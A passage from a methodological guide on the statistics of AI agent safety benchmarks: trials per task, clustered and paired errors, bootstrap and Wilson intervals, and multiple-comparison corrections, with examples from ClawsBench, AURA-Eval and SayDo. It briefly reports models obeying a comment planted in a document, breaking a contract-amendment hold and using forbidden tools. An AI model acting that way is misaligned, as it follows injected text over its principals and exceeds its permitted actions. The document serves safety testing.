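Li and colleagues defend their choice of five trials per task with the pilot, which ran 40 of the 44 tasks 30 times each. They drew k trials of each task at random, split them into two halves, and computed each task's unsafe-action rate in each half. They correlated the two sets of rates across tasks and used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the rate over all k trials. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the reliability was 0.84 at 10 trials, 0.92 at 20 and 0.94 at 30.

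The 0.84 is the reliability for ten trials per task, but the main experiment ran five. By the same formula, the reliability for five trials is about 0.73. Li and colleagues acknowledge that results for individual tasks are noisy at five trials, especially on safety, and rely on averages over all the tasks.

A more important limitation is that this reliability concerns the ordering of tasks. A value near 1 means that repeating the test would show the same tasks to be dangerous for the same model. The calculation does not compare two models. Large differences between tasks raise the reliability but lower the effective sample size. The reliability of k trials is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so the effective sample size equals m/r times the reliability. As the reliability approaches 1, the effective sample size approaches its limit of m/r.

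If a model always fails on 5 of 24 tasks and never on the other 19, a single trial of each task ranks the tasks perfectly by failure rate, with a reliability of 1. But the measured overall failure rate of 21% still comes from only 24 independent observations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 37%.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the Spearman–Brown formula to a question closer to the buyer's. It calculates how many runs on the same task are needed to tell different configurations of an agent apart with a reliability of 0.8. It also warns against pooling raw scores from several tasks, because differences between the tasks would count as differences between the configurations and inflate the correlation.

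### Planning a paired comparison

When a tester runs two models on the same tasks, they can subtract one model's rate from the other's on each task and average the differences. The effect of a task being hard for both models then largely cancels out. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* explains that the standard error of the difference falls as the correlation between the two models' scores rises.

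Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks such a comparison needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/k(A) + σ²(B)/k(B)) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, z₁ and z₂ are the multipliers for the significance level and the power (usually 1.96 and 0.84), σ² is each model's variance within tasks, and k is its number of trials per task. ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two models' underlying rates. It equals the sum of their between-task variances minus twice their covariance.

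Miller's worked example contains an arithmetic error. It assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, and that the correlation between the models is 0.5, which gives a covariance of 1/24. Then ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. Miller prints 1/9 and concludes that detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions, when it takes about 727. A second example, with 198 questions, repeats the error. Raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points, where Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5. In February 2026 the paper's public record listed only the original version of November 2024, so anyone reusing the example should redo the calculation. The formula itself is correct, and the error makes tests larger than necessary.

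For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with r at 0.48 and no correlation between the models, the formula gives the same 43 tasks as before. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives 28 tasks without the correction and 59 at the strictest threshold. Under that assumption, ten trials of each of the 24 existing tasks would have been just enough to reach 80% power without the correction. At the strictest threshold, the comparison would have needed about 43 tasks even with unlimited trials of each.

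Li and colleagues do not report the correlation between the models' results. If most tasks are all-or-nothing, the correlation can hardly be much above 0.5 for this pair, because one model fails on 7% of tasks and the other on 23%, so their results must differ on at least 16%. It may well be lower, given how differently the models failed on individual tasks.

Pairing helps most when the candidates are closely related, such as two versions of one model. The earlier non-inferiority example needed about 1,860 independent trials per model to rule out a 2-point worsening from 5%. The next table shows how many tasks the same test requires when r is 0.48 for both versions.

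| Trials per task | Tasks if the versions' task rates are uncorrelated | Tasks if the correlation is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,864 | 1,059 |
| 5 | 1,089 | 283 |
| 20 | 943 | 138 |

With a correlation of 0.9, most of the differences between tasks cancel, and most of the remaining noise comes from the randomness of individual trials. Repeating each task therefore greatly reduces the number of tasks needed, and 138 tasks with twenty trials each can replace 1,059 tasks with one trial each. Without the correlation, running twenty trials of each task only halves the number of tasks needed.

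In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) also found, across a large set of published results, that paired comparisons usually had more variation between answers to one question than between questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by about 12 points for the gap to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per question reduced it to between 2 and 4.

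This evidence gives some support to repeating tasks, but all of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Unsafe actions may well be different, because one model may fall for a particular trap nearly every time while a rival never does, which leaves a large variance between tasks even after pairing. The ClawsBench figures above suggest running a few trials of each task as a compromise. If the models' correlation is 0.5, then with one trial per task, trial-to-trial variation is about twice the variation between tasks, but with five trials it is less than half. The first few repeats are therefore valuable, and later ones are much less so.

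### An example with many more tasks

Evaluators can avoid the work of writing each task by generating tasks with software. *NETARENA* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates network-repair tasks and runs an agent's commands in an emulated network. Because the system creates each fault, it can automatically check whether the agent repaired the fault and whether any step broke something else, for example by deleting a running service.

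In one experiment, agents had to repair faulty access rules in Kubernetes, software that manages large groups of programs. An agent based on GPT-4o and another based on Qwen2.5-72B had similar rates of correct and safe repairs on 150 queries, but the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe when they were tested on 2,000. A team that stopped at 150 queries might have treated the two as interchangeable.

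This is unsurprising because, if both safety rates are near 50%, the minimum detectable difference is about 16 points with 150 independent queries and about 4 points with 2,000. The additional queries were also new. Repeating the original 150 thirteen times would have produced about as many trials, but much less information if the outcomes depended on the query.

Zhou and colleagues probably overstate the precision of their experiment. They compute their intervals as if all 2,000 queries were independent, but the generator builds the queries from a limited set of fault types and difficulty levels. If an agent consistently mishandles one type of fault, queries of that type behave like repeated trials of a single task. The formula for the effective sample size then applies with m as the number of fault types.

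The same problem arises when a team expands a benchmark by changing the names and dates in its existing tasks. Ten versions of the same trap may provide little more evidence than one. A new task adds the most when it contains a different kind of temptation, involves a different tool or puts the warning somewhere else.

### When more trials of the same task help

A company that wants to know what could go wrong, as well as how often, has good reason to repeat tasks, because some failures are rare on any one task. If a model has a 5% chance of deleting the wrong folder each time it runs a task, five trials will reveal the problem only 23% of the time. It takes 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and 149 if the failure has a 2% chance of occurring in each trial. For tasks where the worst outcome is irreversible, the additional trials may be worth running even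 though they barely improve the estimate of the overall failure rate. Failures much rarer than this will mostly appear only after deployment.

Repeated trials also show whether failures are consistent or erratic. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on testing language models, draws on a study of 14 models with five runs per task. It notes that two models can have the same average score when one fails on a fixed set of tasks and the other on different tasks in each run. A single trial of each task cannot distinguish these patterns. Developers can address a fixed set of failures directly, for instance by blocking an operation or requiring approval, but they have no comparable remedy for failures that vary between runs.

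Five trials often reveal that a model behaves inconsistently on a task, but not always. A model that fails a task half the time will produce five identical results about 6% of the time, so across 24 such tasks, one or two would look consistent by chance. The Princeton researchers also recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity along with the average. That is a reason to run more trials of the tasks with the most serious possible consequences, because the worst of 30 runs is often worse than the worst of five.

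Finally, a buyer may care most about one task. A law firm, for example, might only want to know which assistant respects a hold on amending contracts. Distinguishing a 30% violation rate from a 60% rate on that task with 80% power takes about 40 trials per model, more than the 10 to 20 that ClawsBench ran with each model and harness. The answer would apply only to that scenario.

### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

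A team needs a value for r to plan a test, and it can estimate one from a small pilot. For example, it might run 20 tasks five times each and find an overall unsafe-action rate of 15%.

1. Compute the unsafe-action rate on each task and the variance of those 20 rates. Suppose it is 0.070.
2. For each task, multiply its rate by one minus its rate, and average the results. Here that gives 0.0575.
3. Multiply this average by k/(k − 1), which is 5/4, to correct for the small number of trials. The variance within tasks is 0.072.
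4. Subtract one fifth of that from the variance in step 1, because chance alone makes the measured task rates differ. The variance between tasks is 0.056.
5. Divide it by the sum of the two variances. The result is r = 0.44.

Without the correction in steps 3 and 4, the estimate would have been 0.55. The correction matters most in paired comparisons, where the remaining variance between tasks is small. In Wang's simulations with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of that variance had an error of about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

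A pilot with only 20 tasks gives at best a rough estimate of variance, so the team should calculate the size of the main test for a range of plausible variances. The model used in the pilot should be similar to the candidates. More pilot tasks improve the estimate of the variance between tasks, and more trials of each task improve the estimate of the variance within them.

### Dividing a fixed budget

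If new tasks cost nothing, a tester comparing average rates should run each task once. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this rule for a fixed total number of responses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from data on the knowledge test MMLU, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Its method adds more questions first, then varies the wording of the prompt once the questions run out.

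Safety tasks for agents are expensive to write, which changes the answer. If a new task costs as much as C trials, the best number of trials per task is approximately

√(C × (1 − r) / r).

Suppose each task costs $100 to write and check, each trial costs $4, and r is 0.48. Then C is 25 and the formula gives about five trials per task. With a budget of $12,000 for one model, the options are:

| Trials per task | Tasks affordable | Effective trials |
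|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 115 |
| 3 | 107 | 164 |
| 5 | 100 | 171 |
| 10 | 85 | 160 |
| 20 | 66 | 130 |

Three to ten trials per task gives close to the best result, so the team does not need a precise value of r. If six models share the same tasks, each task's cost is spread over six sets of trials, and the best number of trials per task falls to about two. The best number rises in a paired comparison of closely related models, because less of the variance comes from the tasks.

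Some methods give different tasks different numbers of trials. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between covering tasks and repeating some of them, then uses the disagreement between repeats to limit the possible error. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, this method's confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

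*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes a two-step version of Neyman allocation, a classical method. The tester runs every question a few times, estimates how much its results vary, and then divides the remaining trials among the questions in proportion to their standard deviations, so that questions with mixed results get more trials and those with identical results get no more.

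In safety tests, this method can miss rare catastrophic failures. A task with a 5% chance of a catastrophic action will show no failures in three initial trials about 86% of the time, and the method would then stop running it. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also cites earlier work showing that a small pilot can make this kind of allocation less efficient than giving every task the same number of trials. A safer plan is to set a minimum number of trials for every task, add more for tasks with irreversible consequences, and spend the rest of the budget on new tasks.

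If the budget still does not cover enough tasks, the team should calculate the minimum detectable difference and write it in the test plan before running anything. A test that can only detect differences of 20 points or more is not worth running to rule out a 2-point worsening, although it may still show which traps the model falls into.

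## Computing the error on each rate and on the difference

A model's unsafe rate on a safety test is the number of unsafe trials divided by the total number of trials. The error on that rate can vary widely for the same outcomes, depending on which kinds of variation the calculation includes. The table below gives the number of unsafe trials on each task in an invented example where two models each ran ten tasks five times.

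| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| B minus A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (20 points) |

### These tasks, or all tasks like them

Before calculating anything, the analyst has to decide whether the rates describe how the models behave on these ten tasks or how they would behave across the wider population of similar tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3. Their report deals with correct answers, but the distinction applies equally to unsafe actions.

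If the claim covers only these ten tasks, the error comes entirely from the models' inconsistency between trials of the same task. The standard error then takes two steps:

1. For each task, multiply the unsafe-action rate by one minus that rate, and divide by the number of trials minus one.
2. Add up the results, take the square root and divide by the number of tasks.

For model A this gives an error of 3.7 percentage points. If the claim is about similar tasks in general, the error must also account for the chance selection of the ten tasks, which raises it to 11.9 points.

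NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are probably such a pair, since the gap is clear on the 24 ClawsBench tasks but not for office work in general. A developer checking whether an update broke anything on a fixed set of tasks can use the narrower error. A buyer nearly always needs the wider one, and so does anyone judging an advertisement that calls a model the safest assistant. The test plan should state which error will be used, because a seller who chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the gap significant.

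Even the wider error applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark. Miller describes the wider population of questions as hypothetical and unseen, and few benchmark authors draw their tasks from it at random. The ClawsBench intervals, for example, apply to tasks that the same people might have written in the same way, which may be quite different from the tasks in a buyer's own office.

### The clustered standard error

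The simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n), applied to model A's 50 trials, gives a standard error of 6.0 points. That is about half the correct value for the wider population, because trials of the same task tend to agree. The clustered standard error corrects for this by treating each task as a cluster of related trials. Miller gives a formula that amounts to the following steps, with model A's numbers filled in:

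1. Compute the overall unsafe-action rate, 0.24.
2. Score each trial 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe, subtract 0.24, and add up the results within each task. The sum is 3.8 for task 1, 2.8 for task 2 and −1.2 for each task with no unsafe trials.
3. Square the ten sums and add them together, which gives 31.6.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of trials. The result is 5.62/50, or 11.2 points.
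5. If there are few tasks, multiply by √(m/(m − 1)), where m is the number of tasks. This raises the result to 11.9 points.

If every task has the same number of trials, a spreadsheet can compute the standard error in one line by dividing the standard deviation of the ten task rates by √10.

Miller measured the effect on three question-and-answer tests, using results from Anthropic's models:

| Test | Related questions | Simple error | Clustered error | Ratio |
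|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Several about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP has about one-ninth as many effective questions as actual questions. The correction hardly matters on RACE-H, even though it also has several questions per passage, so an analyst has to compute the clustered error to find out whether it is needed. The correction matters a good deal on ClawsBench, where the published interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 32 points wide and the simple formula would have made it 15.

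Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and some testers set it to zero to remove the noise. Miller advises against this unless users will also run the model at temperature zero. The change alters the behaviour under test, and it can turn variation within tasks into variation between tasks, which more trials of each task cannot reduce. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero every chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

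### Resampling the tasks

The bootstrap estimates error by drawing repeated samples from the test's own results. Li and colleagues used a version that draws whole tasks, called a cluster bootstrap, for all the ClawsBench intervals:

1. Compute the model's unsafe-action rate on each task.
2. Draw 24 tasks at random from the 24 safety tasks, with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
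3. Average the rates of the tasks drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the 95% interval.

For model A in the invented test, a bootstrap that draws ten tasks each time gives an interval of about 4% to 48%, while the clustered standard error gives about 1% to 47%. The bootstrap's limits always stay between 0% and 100%, and it also works for measures that are not simple averages. Miller considers it unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions. The analyst must draw whole tasks, because drawing individual trials would bring back the error of the simple formula.

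The analyst must also identify the right clusters, because separate tasks may share an origin. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 items, in each of which an agent must choose its next action at a risky moment. The items come from 152 recorded agent runs. To make new items from a run, the researchers changed one detail, such as how many people the action would affect or whether anyone would review it. Each run therefore produced about eight items on average, and a model that misjudges one may well misjudge the others from the same run.

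Shang and colleagues tested whether models act unsafely more often when a request has no safe way to complete it. To compute the intervals, they resampled the 152 sources, keeping all the items from each source together. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions rose from 7.0% to 26.8%, a difference of 19.8 points with an interval of 14.3 to 25.6. For the five strongest models, the intervals were about 1.4 times as wide as they would be if all the items were independent. The increase was large enough to remain significant for all 20 models.

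The overall rates used to rank the models have no confidence intervals, and the clustering of items by source could change the conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely on 16.9% of items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 23.6%. Assuming the two models' results are independent, that gap is about 4.2 standard errors if the 1,249 items are unrelated, but only about 1.5 if items from the same source always have the same outcome. A buyer choosing between these two needs the item-level results to compare the models source by source.

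### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A paired comparison takes its standard error from the task-by-task differences between the two models. In the invented test, the differences in rate are 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and four more zeros. They average 0.20, and their standard deviation divided by √10 gives a standard error of 0.079, or 7.9 points.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for B minus A |
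|---|---|---|
| All 100 trials treated as independent | 9.3 points | 2 to 38 points |
| Clustered by task, models treated as independent | 18.5 points | −19 to 59 points |
| Clustered by task and paired | 7.9 points | 2 to 38 points |
| These ten tasks only | 5.5 points | 9 to 31 points |

(For ten tasks, the second and third rows use multipliers from the t-distribution, 2.11 and 2.26, in place of 1.96.)

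Pairing reduces the error from 18.5 to 7.9 points because task 1 was dangerous for both models and tasks 7 to 10 were harmless for both. Ignoring the clustering makes the error too small, and ignoring the pairing makes it too large. The first row does both, and in these data the two mistakes happen to almost cancel, so its interval is close to the third row's.

A reader who has only published standard errors can still compute the paired error if the publisher also reports the correlation between the two models' task scores:

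√(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation).

For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the interval for the difference is about −2 to 34 points if the correlation is zero and about 2 to 30 points if it is 0.5. Whether the interval contains zero therefore depends on the unreported correlation, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Miller recommends publishing paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations along with the scores.

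If one model fails exactly the traps that the other passes, their results are negatively correlated and pairing widens the interval, but the paired interval is still the correct one to report.

### A published result that ignored the clustering

Readers often have to judge results that treat repeated trials as independent. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) studied how the wording of an agent's standing instructions affects its use of forbidden tools. Cartagena and Teixeira ran six models on 42 scenarios that tempt the agent to misuse a tool, each in two wordings, with three runs of every configuration. Of 18 comparisons between instructions, 16 were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They acknowledge that their test ignores the correlation between runs and so makes the errors too small.

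As a check, they repeated the analysis on 100 random selections of the data, each keeping one run of each configuration, or about 84 trials per group. Thirteen of the 16 results remained significant, including all six comparisons between neutral instructions and instructions that stress safety. The other three were the smallest effects. They may still be real, because discarding two-thirds of the data also makes real effects harder to detect.

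The check solves only part of the problem, because the remaining 84 trials still come from 42 scenarios. A stricter check counts each scenario as one observation. With safety instructions, the share of GPT-5.2's trials without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%, an increase that is still more than four standard errors on this count. DeepSeek V3.2's rise from 21% to 38% is less than two standard errors. Cartagena and Teixeira also did not pair the trials, although each model faced the same scenarios under all the instructions, so the true standard errors may be smaller than this check implies. Averaging each scenario's runs under each instruction and comparing the 42 pairs of averages would have dealt with both problems without discarding data.

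### What mixed models add and assume

A generalized linear mixed model estimates the effects of all the models and tasks together. Its basic form for a safety test is

log-odds of an unsafe action = effect of the model + effect of the task,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The analyst estimates a separate effect for each AI model but treats the task effects as random draws from a normal distribution. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* uses this structure for the safety benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench, with one random effect for each prompt (2026) to account for repeated runs.

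Keller and colleagues tried mixed models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages but with narrower intervals, provided that the statistical model suited the data. Mixed models also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. For example, the language models averaged about 83% on both the table questions and the logical fallacy questions in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, but they were more consistent on individual questions about tables. Mixed models also estimate each question's difficulty, which can help evaluators find faulty questions.

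The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The basic form assumes that:

- trials are independent once the calculation has allowed for the task;
- the task effects roughly follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale;
- the gap between two AI models is the same on every task, measured in log-odds.

The last assumption is strong. It implies that if one model's rate is 1% and another's is 2% on an easy task, then the second model's rate must be about 46% on a task where the first's is 30%. The ClawsBench results do not fit this, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often obeyed the planted comment in a document and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, yet the two broke the rule about amending contracts at similar rates.

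An analyst can relax the assumption by adding terms for particular combinations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 language models and 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks, with terms that account for a model doing unusually well or badly on a given benchmark or with a given harness. Twenty-four tasks are too few to estimate such terms reliably or check the shape of the distribution, so the paired calculation is the safer main result for a small safety test. A mixed model is a useful second analysis. If the two disagree, the analyst should look for a failed assumption before trusting the narrower interval.

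### Too few trials for the normal approximation

The rule of 1.96 standard errors to either side relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. The approximation is poor for small samples, especially when the rate is near 0% or 100%, as it is for good safety results.

Bowyer and colleagues, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual 95% intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

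They recommend one of two replacements for independent trials. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 2 unsafe actions in 40 trials, the usual formula gives a range of −2% to 12%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval is 1% to 17%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all rates as equally likely. It then takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of unsafe trials plus one and the number of safe trials plus one. The older Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, tends to be wider than necessary.

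None of these formulas corrects for clustering. For example, Cartagena and Teixeira compute Clopper-Pearson intervals as if repeated runs were independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered standard error gives intervals with the wrong coverage on small clustered tests. They favour a Bayesian model in which each task has its own rate.

A rough alternative is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. With 41 effective trials per model, the interval for GPT-5.4 is about 2% to 19%, compared with the published bootstrap interval of 0% to 15%. The published lower limit of zero cannot be right, because the model took unsafe actions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the upper limit rises from 19% to about 23%, so it would fail the 20% ceiling that it passed on its published interval. A company whose decision depends on a limit this close to the ceiling should run more tasks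 before relying on either method.

### Too few tasks for a small p-value

If an evaluation has few tasks, a statistical test that treats each task as one observation cannot produce a very small p-value, however many trials are run. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) ran six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with a hidden hazard, such as a *Salmonella* culture that the robot must not put in a reagent fridge. The unsafe-action rate, pooled over the models, rose from 14% when the models answered questions about an imagined robot to 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The rate rose in all eleven tasks.

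Alt checked this with an exact sign-flip test. If the setting made no difference, each task's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test computes the average difference for all 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. When the difference has the same sign on all eleven tasks, only the observed signs and their exact reverse give an average that large, so p is 2/2,048, or about 0.001. That is the smallest p-value the test can give with eleven tasks, whether the rate rises by one point on every task or by ninety. Running more than the study's 11,480 episodes on the same tasks could not have lowered it.

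In the invented test, the models' results differ on only five tasks, all in model A's favour. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/2⁵, or about 0.06, although the paired interval excludes zero. That interval assumes the differences are roughly normal, and ten tasks are too few to confirm this, so it is safer to treat the evidence as borderline.

The same limit affects ClawsBench. Li and colleagues compared models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sign of each task's difference but ranks the differences by size. The exact test can reach the strictest threshold of their correction for multiple comparisons, 0.05/45, only if the two models differ on at least eleven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly 28 unsafe trials. If these fell on about six tasks, as the model's wide interval suggests, its comparison with GPT-5.4 could not have produced a p-value below about 0.03.

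Having few tasks also makes the bootstrap interval too narrow. In the invented test, the bootstrap interval for the difference is about 6 to 36 points, compared with 2 to 38 from the t-distribution. Alt computed both kinds of interval and found one comparison where they led to different conclusions. The unsafe-action rate was 7.9 points higher when the models had to write a plan of robot commands than when they described what they would do after seeing an image. The bootstrap interval was 1.1 to 14.4, but the t-distribution interval was −0.1 to 15.8, which included zero, and Alt treated the question as unresolved. It is sensible to check both intervals for any test with only a few dozen tasks.

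### No unsafe actions at all

The bootstrap fails when a model has no unsafe trials, because every resample of zeros averages zero. On OpenClaw without the added instructions, five of the six ClawsBench models had a measured rate of 0%, and Li and colleagues report the interval as 0% to 0%. Taken literally, that interval means the models would never take an unsafe action on any similar task. The usual formula gives the same interval, since p(1 − p) is zero.

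The rule of three gives a quick and more realistic limit. After n independent trials with no unsafe actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same calculation gives Kaur's figure of 299 clean trials for a 1% ceiling.

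For a clustered test, the analyst has to decide what to count as n. The five ClawsBench models each had up to 120 trials on 24 tasks:

| What counts as one observation | n | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each trial | 120 | 2.5% |
| Each effective trial, with an intraclass correlation of 0.48 | 41 | 7% |
| Each task | 24 | 12% |

If a model has no unsafe trials, we cannot estimate how strongly its failures would cluster within tasks, so the cautious choice is to count tasks rather than trials. The 12% limit is one-sided, which fits because the concern is how bad the model could be. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 14%.

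In *SayDo*, GPT-6 Astra took no unsafe action in 100 simulator episodes, but those episodes covered only ten tasks. (Alt excluded an eleventh because the model never created that task's hazard.) The upper limit on the model's unsafe rate is 3% if each episode counts as an independent observation and 26% if each task does. A buyer comparing GPT-6 Astra with a model that had a few unsafe episodes should use the higher limit unless there is good evidence that repeated episodes of the same task are independent.

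## Comparing many models without being misled by chance

A test at the 5% level will show a false difference between two equally safe models one time in twenty. Six models make 15 pairs, and a tester may compare each pair on several measures, then repeat the comparisons under other instructions. Each extra test adds another chance of a false finding. The table shows how false findings accumulate if all six models are identical and the tester makes no correction.

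| Comparison | Tests | Expected false findings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, one measure | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Six models, one measure | 15 | 0.75 | 37% |
| Six models, three measures | 45 | 2.25 | 74% |
| Six models, three measures, two settings | 90 | 4.5 | 93% |

Fifteen independent tests would give a 54% chance of at least one false finding. The chance here is 37% because the pairs share models, and a model with a lucky score looks different from several others at once. False findings therefore tend to occur in groups, so three significant results that all involve one model are weaker evidence than three from separate pairs. The figures in the last two rows are somewhat too high because they assume that the measures and settings are independent.

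### Corrections and what each one controls

A correction applies to a family of tests, meaning the set of comparisons across which the tester wants to limit false findings. The three common procedures all sort the family's m p-values from smallest to largest. At the 5% level they then work as follows:

- **Bonferroni:** a result is significant if its p-value is at most 0.05/m.
- **Holm:** compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Stop at the first failure. That result and all those after it are not significant.
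- **Benjamini-Hochberg:** compare the kth smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m. Find the last one that passes. That result and all those before it are significant.

Here are the thresholds for an invented family of five tests.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, passes | 0.010, passes | 0.010, passes |
| 0.011 | 0.010, fails | 0.0125, passes | 0.020, passes |
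| 0.020 | 0.010, fails | 0.0167, fails | 0.030, passes |
| 0.045 | 0.010, fails | not reached | 0.040, fails |
| 0.200 | 0.010, fails | not reached | 0.050, fails |

Four results would be significant without correction, three under Benjamini-Hochberg, two under Holm and one under Bonferroni.

Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false finding in the family. Holm never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni, so it is usually the better choice. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. If that rate is held at 5% and the method yields 20 findings, about one may be false. That is tolerable in a list of leads to investigate, but not when a company intends to advertise one of the 20. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*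 (2026) uses Holm for its conclusions and Benjamini-Hochberg only to check whether those conclusions depend on the stricter rule.

The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can determine whether a correlation counts as significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models. Six of the correlations linked one of its new measures to existing benchmarks. Three of those six were significant both without correction and with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but none were significant with the Holm correction.

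Software often reports Holm's result as adjusted p-values, which readers compare directly with 0.05. The adjustment multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, then raises any result lower than the one before it to match. Because of this last step, all three unresolved gaps in the MMLU reanalysis by Chandrahas have an adjusted p-value of 0.065, which does not mean that the evidence for each is equally strong.

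Other methods are designed for a particular kind of comparison and can be less strict because they account for the errors that the comparisons share. Dunnett's method compares several candidates with one reference, such as the model now in service. Hsu's method, known as multiple comparisons with the best, compares each model with the best of the others to identify those that cannot be the best. Tukey's method compares every pair. The table shows how large a gap must be, in standard errors, when six models are measured with equal precision in a large test.

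| Purpose | Method | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | No correction | 1.96 |
| Ruling models out as the safest | Hsu (one-sided) | 2.23 |
| Five candidates against one reference | Dunnett | 2.51 |
| Every pair | Tukey | 2.85 |
| Every pair on three measures | Bonferroni | 3.26 |

A developer that only needs to know how five candidates compare with its current model would lose power by testing all 15 pairs.

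### Holm's procedure on the 45 ClawsBench tests

Li and colleagues compared the 15 pairs on the unsafe-action rate, on the share of ordinary tasks completed, and on the share of safety tasks completed without a violation. The strongest results they report both concern ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 24 percentage points more of them than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (p = 0.006), and GLM-5 completed 21 points more (p = 0.007). Holm's procedure then takes one step:

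1. The smallest reported p-value is 0.006.
2. The first threshold is 0.05/45, or 0.0011.
3. Since 0.006 is larger, the procedure stops, and none of the 45 differences is significant.

The adjusted p-value is 45 × 0.006, or 0.27. If the family included only the 15 tests of task success, the first threshold would be 0.0033 and the adjusted p-value would be 0.09, so the result would still fail. It would pass only in a family of eight or fewer tests.

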